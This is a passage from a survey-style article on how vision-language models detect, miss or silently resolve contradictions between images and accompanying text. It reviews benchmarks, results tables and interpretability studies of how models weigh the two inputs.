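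| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 81.2 |
| InstructBLIP-T5-XXL | 63.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 | – |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8 | 71.4 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5 | 75.0 | 15.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1 | 77.0 | 14.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 |

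Almost no model scores between the two leaders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest. The exception is InstructBLIP, an older open model whose score is misleading. The cheaper models from OpenAI and Google do about as badly as the open models, so the gap isn't simply between commercial and open models. Most of the weaker models go along with either the photograph or the caption without mentioning the contradiction. Many of them follow the photograph, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tend to follow the caption in the few cases where they miss the contradiction.

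Most of the weaker models report more conflicts when they write their own answers than when they choose from a list. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate rises from 13.6% to 39.9% overall, and from 3.5% to 54.8% with captions that name the wrong animal. It evidently detected many of these contradictions but did not choose the "conflicting" option when a specific answer was also available. The instructions also differ slightly. The multiple-choice instruction is to pick the option "best supported" by both sources, which could lead a model to pick the closest fit, while the free-form instruction is to give an answer only if both sources clearly support it. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement comes from this difference in wording.

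GPT-5 reported a conflict in about 88% of its usable free-form answers, nearly the same rate as when given answer options. Its rate across all free-form responses is lower mostly because 8% of them were unusable, many of them empty.

### Numbers, positions and model size

Even the best models detect some kinds of contradiction better than others. With four options, GPT-5 detected 95.5% of wrong colours and 93.1% of wrong materials, but only 75.7% of wrong numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on numbers, at 85.8%. The contrast is clearest in GPT-4.1 Mini's free-form answers, which reported 66.2% of wrong colours but only 3.4% of wrong numbers. A model has to count correctly to notice a wrong number in a caption, whereas it only has to recognise a colour to notice that a hydrant described as yellow is red.

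Scores are lowest for environmental details, such as the weather or terrain, at 57.9% for GPT-5 and 66.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by the error margins, though, this category has only about a dozen cases. The weakness with numbers is the safer finding because it rests on roughly 200 cases. People may also disagree about some environmental details, such as whether a sky is cloudy.

Popordanoska and colleagues also wrote 271 captions that misstated a position, such as placing a dog behind a man instead of in front of him. GPT-5 detected 68.2% of these errors when given answer options and 56.2% in free-form answers, although nearly a third of its free-form answers were unusable. InternVL 1.5 detected 4.4% when given options. InstructBLIP fell from 31.2% with options to 0.4% without them, which suggests that it had been picking the "conflicting" option for reasons largely unrelated to the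 picture.

Larger models didn't consistently do better. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose "conflicting" more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (16.1% against 7.8%), but Qwen3-VL-30B chose it less often than Qwen3-VL-8B. The second pair is a poor test of size, because Qwen3-VL-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. In free-form answers, the two Qwen3-VL models performed almost equally. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than size did in either comparison. After fine-tuning on similar examples, LLaVA-1.5 went from reporting no conflicts to reporting 77% of them.

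### High scores and false alarms

All the detection figures so far come from inputs that contain a contradiction. To check for false alarms, Popordanoska and colleagues also ran several open models on a mix of altered and original captions. When the caption is original, the right choice is the answer that both the image and the caption support.

| Model | Right on contradictory pairs (%) | Right on consistent pairs (%) | Right overall (%) |
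|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-T5-XXL | 63.5 | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.3 | 92.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.3 | 94.6 | 47.8 |

InstructBLIP's large lead disappears once we account for false alarms. It got 57% of the consistent pairs wrong. The published figures don't show which wrong options it chose, but we can estimate this from the main test, where it picked the one option that neither source supported only 3% of the time. A consistent pair has two such options. If InstructBLIP avoided them to the same extent, they account for about 7 of the 57 points, and the other 50 are false alarms. On this estimate, it declared a conflict in half of the consistent pairs and 64% of the contradictory ones, so its warnings are very weak evidence of a contradiction.

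InstructBLIP flags too much, and the other two models flag too little. Both errors leave the models close to 50% overall, so the overall column doesn't show the difference.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro aren't in this comparison, so their false alarm rates on CLASH are unknown. Their scores vary a lot with the kind of detail, so they aren't simply choosing "conflicting" regardless of the input. They could still raise a moderate number of false alarms, and another benchmark gives some reason to suspect that GPT-5 does.

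*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) asked models to explain what is wrong with a caption and to draw a box around the evidence in the image. The test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images. The errors are real mistakes by captioning models and image generators, so they are less artificial than a swapped word. GPT-5 graded the explanations, including its own, on a scale that the researchers converted to 100 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each scored 70, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 44.

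Some of the captions contain no error, and on these the order is almost reversed. InternVL3.5-8B scored 82, Qwen3-VL-30B 64 and GPT-5 only 58. The grading instructions give a clearly wrong answer one point out of five, or 20 on the converted scale. If all of GPT-5's answers were either clearly right or clearly wrong, a score of 58 would mean that it found fault with about half of the correct captions. The task may have encouraged this, since it is about explaining errors. Still, GPT-5 was the best at explaining real errors and also the most likely to report imaginary ones, which matters to a marketplace where most listings are accurate.

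The models were much worse at pointing to the error than at describing it. A model's box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box made up at least half of the total area the two covered. GPT-5's boxes met this threshold 17.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-30B's 22.8%. With a 30% threshold, GPT-5 led with 34.1%. Some of these failures may be reasonable disagreements, since it isn't obvious where to draw a box when a caption mentions a dog that isn't there. But a reviewer who used GPT-5's boxes to check its explanations would often be looking at the wrong part of the picture.

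### Models from 2026

The newest models in the published CLASH results are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 include newer models, but none measures how often a model mentions, without being asked, that an image contradicts the accompanying text.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the writing on signs in 5,111 photographs, most of them street scenes, so that it pointed to the wrong place. They then asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the coordinates of each scene. The median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with the misleading ones. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of the false location (8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models had to give coordinates without any reasoning, which left them no room to object, so these figures measure how far the signs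 misled them but not whether they noticed the contradiction.

The best evidence on whether models object to a contradiction without being warned about it comes from a test with no images. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and one that a changed value or assumption makes impossible. In one impossible version, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down, but the other data imply that the end lifts off its support. The prompt didn't mention possible flaws, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", which is the same kind of hint as CLASH's fourth option.

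Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Older and smaller models rejected far fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Sonnet 5 often ran the check that would have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it wrote that the gauge reading confirmed that the end had stayed down. This is close to affirmation, because the model treated the contradictory reading as support for its answer.

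Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 came in between, missing 12 of their 90 impossible problems, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem and gave the status as "solved". Software that read only the status would not detect the flaw, which an engineer would find by reading the whole reply. The gap that Yan and colleagues found between GPT-4o's reasoning and its answers persists in some much newer models, though here it affects few replies.

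False alarms were rare in this test except from the open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the solvable problems and 10 of the impossible ones, citing only the difficulty of the calculation. Its rejections, like InstructBLIP's conflict reports, are therefore weak evidence about the input. Yang and Wang also changed the statuses available to four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the defect and a reason. Three of the four then rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones. As with CLASH, the available responses affected how many flaws the models reported.

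A model can compare two statements in a text without using vision, which is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if the model was right consistently, across variants and repeated tries. The best model reached 92.4% under this stricter scoring. Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

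Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Kelly and colleagues' exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These figures partly reflect the choice of questions. Each group was built from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. It mostly tests elementary skills, not the detection of contradictions. But a model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph will also miss a caption that gives the wrong number, even if it usually points out the mismatches it detects.

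## How a model arrives at one answer from two conflicting inputs

VLMs learn to connect words with pictures largely from images paired with text about them. Given a photograph of a running shoe, for example, the model learns to predict the caption one token at a time. If the photograph is dark, the word "laces" in the caption helps the model identify the object, and if the caption is vague, the photograph helps it predict what comes next. Treating the image and text as evidence about one object therefore lowers the model's error throughout training, while checking whether they belong together hardly helps because they nearly always do.

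On this argument, a model that receives the running shoe with the title "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes" merges the two because merging worked on its training data. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes mismatched pairs labeled as such, then compare how they handle contradictions. Fine-tuning comes closest to this test. LLaVA-1.5 reported none of the conflicts in CLASH until Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned it on similar examples. But fine-tuning can teach a model almost any behavior, so its success doesn't show why the model lacked this one. The rest of the evidence comes from models that were already trained, and it is better evidence of whether they merge their inputs than of how they came to do so.

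### Adding up the evidence

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions about images, with and without an accompanying text. With the image alone, the models answered 82.5% to 86.8% of the questions correctly. When the text agreed with the image, they answered 94.0% to 95.9% correctly. When the text contradicted the image, 30.1% to 47.3% of answers matched the image, and most of the others matched the text. Only 11% to 13% matched neither, so few answers could have reported a conflict.

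So the text pulls the answer towards itself whether it is right or wrong. The model might do this by following whichever input is clearer and ignoring the other, or by adding up the evidence from both. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested these explanations on four small open models, using 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes. Each question came with a passage and an image that supported different answers. The researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards one of the two answers when it had only the passage, only the image, both, or neither. They also blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to weaken the evidence step by step. Their formula for the outcome is a sum:

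$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the VLM prefers the text's answer to the image's. *e*ₜ (text) and *e*ᵥ (image) are how far each input alone moves those odds, positive towards the text's answer and negative towards the image's. π₀ is the leaning that the question alone produces. The weights β show whether the VLM counts one kind of evidence more heavily when it has both.

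The researchers fitted the two weights on cases where at most one input was degraded, then used them to predict cases where both were degraded. The weighted sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident input explained only 45% to 61%. Adding a term that lets the weight of the text depend on the image barely changed the fit. This supports the merging argument, because a model that discounted a title once the photograph contradicted it should need such a term.

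In the shoe example, suppose the title alone moves the log-odds by 3 towards "Oxford" and the photograph alone moves them by 4 towards "running shoe". If both weights are 1 and the question favours neither answer, the sum is −1, which gives "running shoe" a 73% chance against "Oxford". If the photograph is blurry and contributes only 1, the sum is +2 and "Oxford" has an 88% chance. The title and the photograph contradict each other in both cases, but the sum has no term that represents the contradiction.

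A VLM can also give image evidence more weight than text and still follow the text, if the passage states its answer clearly and the image gives only weak evidence for a different one. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the reported text bias to stronger evidence in the text.

When a question has one answer, merging evidence in this way leads to silent side-taking, because the answer can match only one of the conflicting inputs. A description of the whole shoe needs several answers. If a model settles the colour, material and type separately, the colour may come from the photograph and the material from the title. The result would be the red leather Oxford with a sporty sole, which is an affirmation. Barua and colleagues didn't test descriptions, so this explanation of them is a guess.

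Their measure also compares only the two competing answers, so it can't show how much probability a model gave to pointing out the conflict. Nor does a good fit reveal the cause. The formula comes from research on human perception, where people combine sight and sound in much the same way, and people didn't learn to do so from captions. (Their senses do usually agree, though, much as captions and photographs do.)

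### Which input wins

The best-known answer is that models trust the text over the image. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions in four tasks and described a "blind faith in text". The models had to answer questions about everyday photographs, documents and mathematical figures, and identify the brand behind a web page. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. For the web pages, the misleading text was a false brand name in the page's code. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

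The main measure is the text preference ratio:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

Here *p* with the subscript "text" is the share of answers that match the model's answer from the text alone, and *p* with the subscript "image" is the share that match its answer from the image alone. The researchers counted only questions on which those two answers differ. The ratio excludes answers that match neither input, which would include blends and reports of a conflict. It therefore shows which input a model tends to follow when it follows one, but not how often it follows either one. The table gives the ratio for six of the models when the text was wrong.

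| Model | Photographs (%) | Documents (%) | Mathematics (%) | Web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

Seven of the ten models followed the text more often than the image on photographs, eight did so on mathematics, five on documents and three on web pages. "Blind faith" fairly describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy on photographs fell from 79.5% to 28.7% when the text was wrong, but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy barely changed.

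Within the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text-following ratio on photographs fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion. Instructions had little effect; telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image rather than the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. Models followed the text more when they were sure of their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only one, as would be expected if they added up the evidence from both inputs.

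Deng and colleagues blame a different feature of training, namely that VLMs start from language models and so learn from far more pure text than from images with text. With *N* text-only examples and *M* examples that include images, they derive an upper limit on a model's expected error for each kind of data. The limit for data with images contains the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

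where ε stands for the error that comes from learning both kinds of data together. The limit for pure text has *M* in place of *N* on top. If 90% of the examples are pure text, this term is nine times as large for data with images.

That may help explain why models handle images less reliably than text. But an upper limit on average error doesn't determine which input a model follows when the two conflict. The explanation also doesn't easily account for models that favour the image, since their developers started from language models too. It is compatible with the argument about matching pairs, which concerns why a model merges its inputs at all, not which input has more influence.

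A model's preference for the image or the text can reverse as the task gets harder. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave five models mismatched images and text in five tasks. One task showed a drawing of a network and a table of its connections, and asked whether two points were connected. The models tended to follow the table when the network was small and the drawing when it was large. With 32 or more links, most relied on the drawing alone. When asked to find where a polynomial equals zero, they followed the formula in the simplest cases and moved towards the graph in harder ones. Across models and tasks, the share of image-based answers minus the share of text-based answers ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 percentage points.

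In both tasks, the difficulty comes mainly from the text. Long tables are hard to trace and cubic equations are hard to solve, but the graphs became hardly any harder to read because the solutions were marked in red. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* instead made the image harder to use.

In a 2026 paper, the prompt misstated how many objects were in the picture, and models stopped correcting the error as the actual number rose.

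The shift can be abrupt. Pan and colleagues blurred images until Qwen3-VL's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. When a contradictory text accompanied the image, the same blurring reduced the share of answers matching the image from 47.3% to 3.2%. The model could still answer most questions from the blurred images, but it almost never gave the image's answer when a clear text contradicted it.

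Persuasive text can also overturn answers that a model gets right from the image. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with 2,000 questions about pictures and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages in favour of a tempting wrong option, using repetition, apparent logic, claimed expertise or emotional language. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. It fell furthest, to 43.5%, when the messages used apparent logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself kept 84.6% of its answers, while GPT-4o mini kept 16.3%. GPT-4o kept 80% to 87% when the messages offered arguments or emotional appeals, but only 26.4% when they simply repeated the wrong answer.

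Unlike a product title, these messages come from the user and tell the model what to answer, so some of the drop may reflect deference to the user rather than a preference for text over images. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning and required a fixed answer format, so the models had little chance to work through the contradiction or mention it.

Other models tend to follow the image. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They showed each model a passage that contradicted the model's answer from memory, either as text or as a picture of the same text. On one of their two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text. For most open models the difference was small.

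When a text and a picture of a different text contradicted each other, their order often determined which one the model followed. On the same dataset, InternVL3-8B nearly always followed the text if the text came last, but followed the picture almost four times as often as the text if the picture came last. Eight of the 13 models favored a different input when the order was reversed on this dataset, and six did on the other. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite effect in Phi-3.5, where text had more influence when it came first, so neither position is stronger in every model.

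Lee and colleagues call the preferred input "essentially arbitrary". Differences in evidence strength probably explain part of the variation, but they don't explain why changing the order of the same two inputs changes which one the model prefers. All the pictures in this experiment showed writing, so the results may not hold for photographs.

### What the model's activations contain

A model that answers from the title may not have recognised the shoe in the photograph, or it may have recognised the shoe but not used that information. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) examines the internals of four models with about 7 billion parameters each to distinguish these cases.

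One study paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models either what the image showed or what the caption said. Each question specified which input to use, so it had a right answer. The images came from four collections of labelled objects and one collection of birds labelled by colour. The models chose from five options, including the image's label and the caption's.

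Almost every model was less accurate when the inputs conflicted than when it had a single input, and most wrong answers were the label from the input the question wasn't about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported what the image showed when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL answered 91.7% of the image questions correctly on Pascal VOC, which contains ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10, which contains very small images. Matching captions usually improved accuracy, as Pan and colleagues also found.

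Hua and colleagues considered three explanations for the errors. The model might not represent both inputs, it might not detect that they conflict, or its internal representation might favour the wrong one.

To check whether the models represent both inputs, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. These are computed in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. One probe predicted the object in the image and another the object in the caption. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers, whichever input the question was about, so the models had kept both facts.

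The researchers trained another probe to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. Its accuracy rose through the layers and approached 100% in the last ones. This accuracy peaked later than that of the probes for the separate facts, as expected if a model first identifies what each input contains and then how the two relate. Results were similar on the other collections except the birds, where accuracy was lower.

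The probe might only memorise which labels go together, so Hua and colleagues trained it on two thirds of the labels and tested it on pairs made from the rest. It still did well in the middle layers and slightly worse in the late ones. It had more difficulty with pairs that combined a label from training with a new one. None of these pairs matched, but in the early layers the probe classified nearly all of them as matching. The probe therefore detects agreement in general, but only after the early layers, and its near-perfect score in the last layers depends partly on having seen the labels in training.

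Tang and colleagues found similar signals in three models that write out their reasoning. Probes for conflict reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 and worked best about 70% to 80% of the way through the layers.

If a model represents both facts and their disagreement, one fact may still stand out more than the other. To measure this, Hua and colleagues used k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, on the activations from mismatched pairs. They asked for as many groups as there were labels. One can picture 1,000 mismatched listings sorted into piles. If each pile contains one kind of photograph with all sorts of titles, the photographs dominate the representation. If each pile contains one kind of title, the titles dominate. The V-measure scores how well the piles match a set of labels:

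$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Here *h* is high when each pile contains only one label, and *c* is high when all items with the same label are in the same pile. Both range from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated *V* for the image labels and for the caption labels, then subtracted the score for the misleading input from the score for the input the question asked about.

For image questions, Qwen2.5-VL's difference was +0.57 on Pascal VOC, where it did well, and −0.28 on CIFAR-100, where it got only 31.4% right. Across all combinations of model, collection and question, the difference correlated with accuracy at 0.94. Part of this correlation is expected because the activations came from the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. Cases where a model is about to answer "cat" will tend to resemble one another there, so the grouping may reflect an answer the model has already computed.

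### Attention heads that favour one input

To find out what causes the choice, researchers have to change something inside the model. Each layer contains many attention heads, which separately draw information from other tokens. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10 and observed how the model's answers changed on 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC.

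Some attention heads, called promotion heads, push the answer towards the image or towards the caption regardless of the question. Others, called router heads, push it towards whichever input the question asks about. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy before and after multiplying the output of one head of each kind by 10.

| Question and collection | Unchanged (%) | Router head (%) | Image head (%) | Caption head (%) |
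|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Image, CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| Image, bird colours | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| Caption, Pascal VOC | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| Caption, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| Caption, bird colours | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

The heads were identified using Pascal VOC but had broadly similar effects on the other datasets. Amplifying the image head, for example, lowered accuracy on caption questions about bird colours by 34.6 points. But no single head controls the choice, since Qwen2.5-VL got fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 image questions right even with the image head amplified. Multiplying a head's output by 10 takes the model well outside its normal operation, so the size of these effects doesn't show how much the heads matter in ordinary use.

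Pan and colleagues used a less drastic method called activation patching. They ran a model with only the image and recorded each head's output just before it answered, then did the same with only the text. They then ran it with both inputs, replacing one head's output with a recorded one. A head scored highly only if the recording from the image moved the answer towards the image and the recording from the text moved it towards the text. The highest-scoring heads were in similar places whether the researchers used a few examples or many. Shifting the attention of these "arbitration heads" towards one input moved the model's answers towards that input, which is good evidence that these heads help cause the choice.

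Something similar happens when an image conflicts with background knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. In eight of the models, activations for the blue banana differed from those for an ordinary yellow one by about the same amount (within 10%) whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". These models had evidently registered the change of colour even when they favoured "yellow".

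The researchers then replaced the activations partway through nine of the models with those from the ordinary banana. This switched between 60% and 84% of the answers from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour, and most of the effect came from the image tokens. The experiment shows where the colour information is, but it amounts to giving the model a different picture. It therefore doesn't explain why a model that has registered blue still answers "yellow".

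The safest conclusion is that a model can contain the information needed to notice a contradiction and still answer without using it. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples to find one particular signal, but finding that signal doesn't mean that any later part of the model uses it. Probes could tell from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether image and text agreed with near-perfect accuracy, yet the same model confirmed only 3.3% of the contradictions on Yan and colleagues' web pages and documents when asked about them. The comparison is loose, because a caption with one wrong noun is much simpler than a crowded page. Hua and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and simple labels, so the signal may be weaker for subtler mismatches, such as a slightly wrong shade or a missing charger.

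The probe results also suggest that models learn more in training than how to merge matching inputs, since their activations clearly show whether the inputs agree. This may be because some training captions fit their images badly, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell when an image is a poor guide to the caption.

### Keeping track of where a fact came from

A model that merges its inputs might lose track of which input a detail came from, and report that a photograph shows leather because the title mentions it. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested 11 open models for this. They paired photographs with captions of unrelated scenes and asked what was in either the image or the caption. Their selectivity score is the share of valid answers that came from the requested input minus the share that came from the other. A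 score of 1 means the model always used the requested input, and 0 means it used both inputs equally often.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models scored much lower, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0. The captions had little in common with the images, which probably made the two sources easier to keep apart than similar inputs, such as a running shoe and an Oxford.

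Many VLMs mark the beginning and end of an image with special tokens, and the prompts in this experiment introduced the caption with the word "Caption". In three of the best models, removing or swapping these markers lowered selectivity but left it above 0. The models still reported what the image showed well, because image tokens differ from text tokens even before the language model processes them. They fell to about chance on caption questions, because a caption without its marker is just another piece of text in the prompt. The same could happen to a listing's title, description and seller's notes, so a marketplace has good reason to label each clearly.

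Qwen2.5-VL-32B could find the caption almost as well without a marker when the researchers called it "text", but the marker made a large difference when they called it a "document". They also trained small changes to the activations at the markers, and these changes made the model report the wrong input nearly every time.

Capable models can keep the image and the text separate when a question specifies which one to use. A shopper who asks whether a shoe is waterproof doesn't specify the photograph or the title, so the model can draw on both without having confused them.

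### The same content as text and as an image

The form of an input can change a model's answer even when nothing conflicts. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a benchmark that presents each question as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions cover general knowledge, science and mathematics. The researchers first had each model copy out the text in the picture, and based their main scores only on the questions it copied correctly.

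The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The lowest scores partly reflect a lack of ability. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got only 29.5% of the general-knowledge questions right as plain text, and a model that is mostly guessing will often change its answer. Phi-4 is more clearly inconsistent. It solved 85.9% of one set of mathematics problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three.

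Most models did best with plain text, although InternVL3-14B did slightly better with pictures on several sets. A harder version, REST+, also varied the font, resolution and colour of the writing. The font made little difference, but low resolution hurt some models, and most models did better with coloured text than with black. No model gave the same answer across all versions of a question more than 72.1% of the time.

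These results complicate any comparison between a title and the writing in a photograph. If the title gives a shoe's size as 10 and the box in the picture is marked 9, a model may read both numbers correctly and still make better use of the one in the title.

van Sprang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. In the open models, they measured how often the activations for an image of an object were more similar to those for its own name than to those for any other name. Models with more such matches also tended to answer more consistently on REST. Bringing the two kinds of representation closer together might therefore make answers more consistent, but the researchers didn't test whether it does.

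## How accepting a contradiction differs from other hallucinations

If a VLM follows the caption in CLASH and calls the red fire hydrant yellow, it has hallucinated according to the photograph but is correct according to the caption. If it answers "red", it is correct according to the photograph and wrong according to the caption. Researchers designed most hallucination tests for cases where the image is the only evidence and any departure from it is an error. These tests are of little use for contradictory inputs, because they can give a full score to a model that never mentions the contradiction.

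### The main kinds of hallucination and their tests

The simplest kind of hallucination is an invented object. For example, a model describes a dog on a lawn and adds a frisbee that isn't there. A model can also name the right objects but get an attribute or a relation wrong, such as placing a dog behind a man when it is in front of him. Background knowledge can override the picture, as when models call a blue banana yellow. A model can also accept a false premise in the question. When asked what brand of watch a runner is wearing, it names a brand even though the runner's wrists are bare.

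CHAIR, introduced in 2018, measures only invented objects. It is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that don't appear in the image, according to people's labels and descriptions. A caption with a dog, a bench and an imaginary frisbee scores one third. Colours and positions don't count, so "a yellow fire hydrant" gets a perfect score of zero for a photograph of a red one.

POPE (2023) replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a frisbee in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present and half are about objects that are absent, so a model that always says yes gets half of them wrong. Some of the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside what is in the picture, because models are especially likely to invent those. HallusionBench (2023) tests whether background knowledge overrides the picture, and also includes visual illusions. Some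 of its images have an original and an edited version, such as a chart with changed figures. A model that answers from memory gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

In all three, the right answer is whatever the image shows. That is reasonable when the only text is a question, but not when the image comes with a caption or a product title and either the image or the text could be wrong.

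False-premise questions come closest to the contradictions in product listings. HaloQuest, for example, includes questions about objects that aren't in the picture. Such a question is a text that contradicts the image, and a model that accepts its premise treats the two as compatible. But the picture is enough to correct the question about the watch. In the shoe listing, the shopper's question may be sound, and the picture can't show whether the seller wrote the wrong title or uploaded the wrong photograph.

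Recent models still accept many false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an 80.0% success rate at rejecting them, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These figures cover false premises in general, so they don't show how often the models reject one that an image contradicts.

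### Where affirmation fits

The table shows how three marking rules would treat four answers to the question "What kind of shoe is this?", asked about the running shoe with the Oxford title.

| Answer | Image is the truth | Title is the truth | Conflict must be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A running shoe" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "A leather Oxford" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "A leather Oxford with a sporty sole" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
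| "The title and picture show different shoes" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The third answer is an affirmation, and a test that treats the title as correct would accept it. A test that treats the image as correct can also accept an affirmation. If the question is what colour the shoe is, "It's a red leather Oxford" gives the colour in the photograph, and a grader who checks only the colour will mark it correct. The answer matches the image on one point and the title on another, and the error is in combining them.

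Popordanoska and colleagues argue that detecting contradictions should be treated as a separate ability. Ordinary visual questions test whether a model can answer from one trusted source, and hallucination benchmarks test whether it stays faithful to the picture. Their main reason is that a model can do both without comparing two sources, just as it can decline unanswerable questions without doing so. In one of their examples, a radiology report refers to the wrong patient. A model could describe the scan flawlessly and still miss the mix-up.

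The rule that image and caption count as equally valid, called a "dual ground truth", doesn't quite fit the material in CLASH. Every contradiction there comes from an altered caption, so the photograph is always right. If it shows a red hydrant, a model that answers "red" is correct, whatever the caption says. The rule makes more sense for a marketplace, which doesn't know whether the photo or the description in a listing is wrong.

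One could object that no new category is needed. A model that calls the red hydrant yellow has made an ordinary attribute error, and the familiar cause is that text had too much influence on the answer. It makes little difference whether "yellow" came from a caption, a leading question or background knowledge. Deng and colleagues' finding that false descriptions lowered accuracy fits this view. The CLASH results fit it too, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly gave the caption's answer on the few contradictions they missed. If the objection is right, training that makes models rely more on images should fix accepted contradictions along with other errors caused by text.

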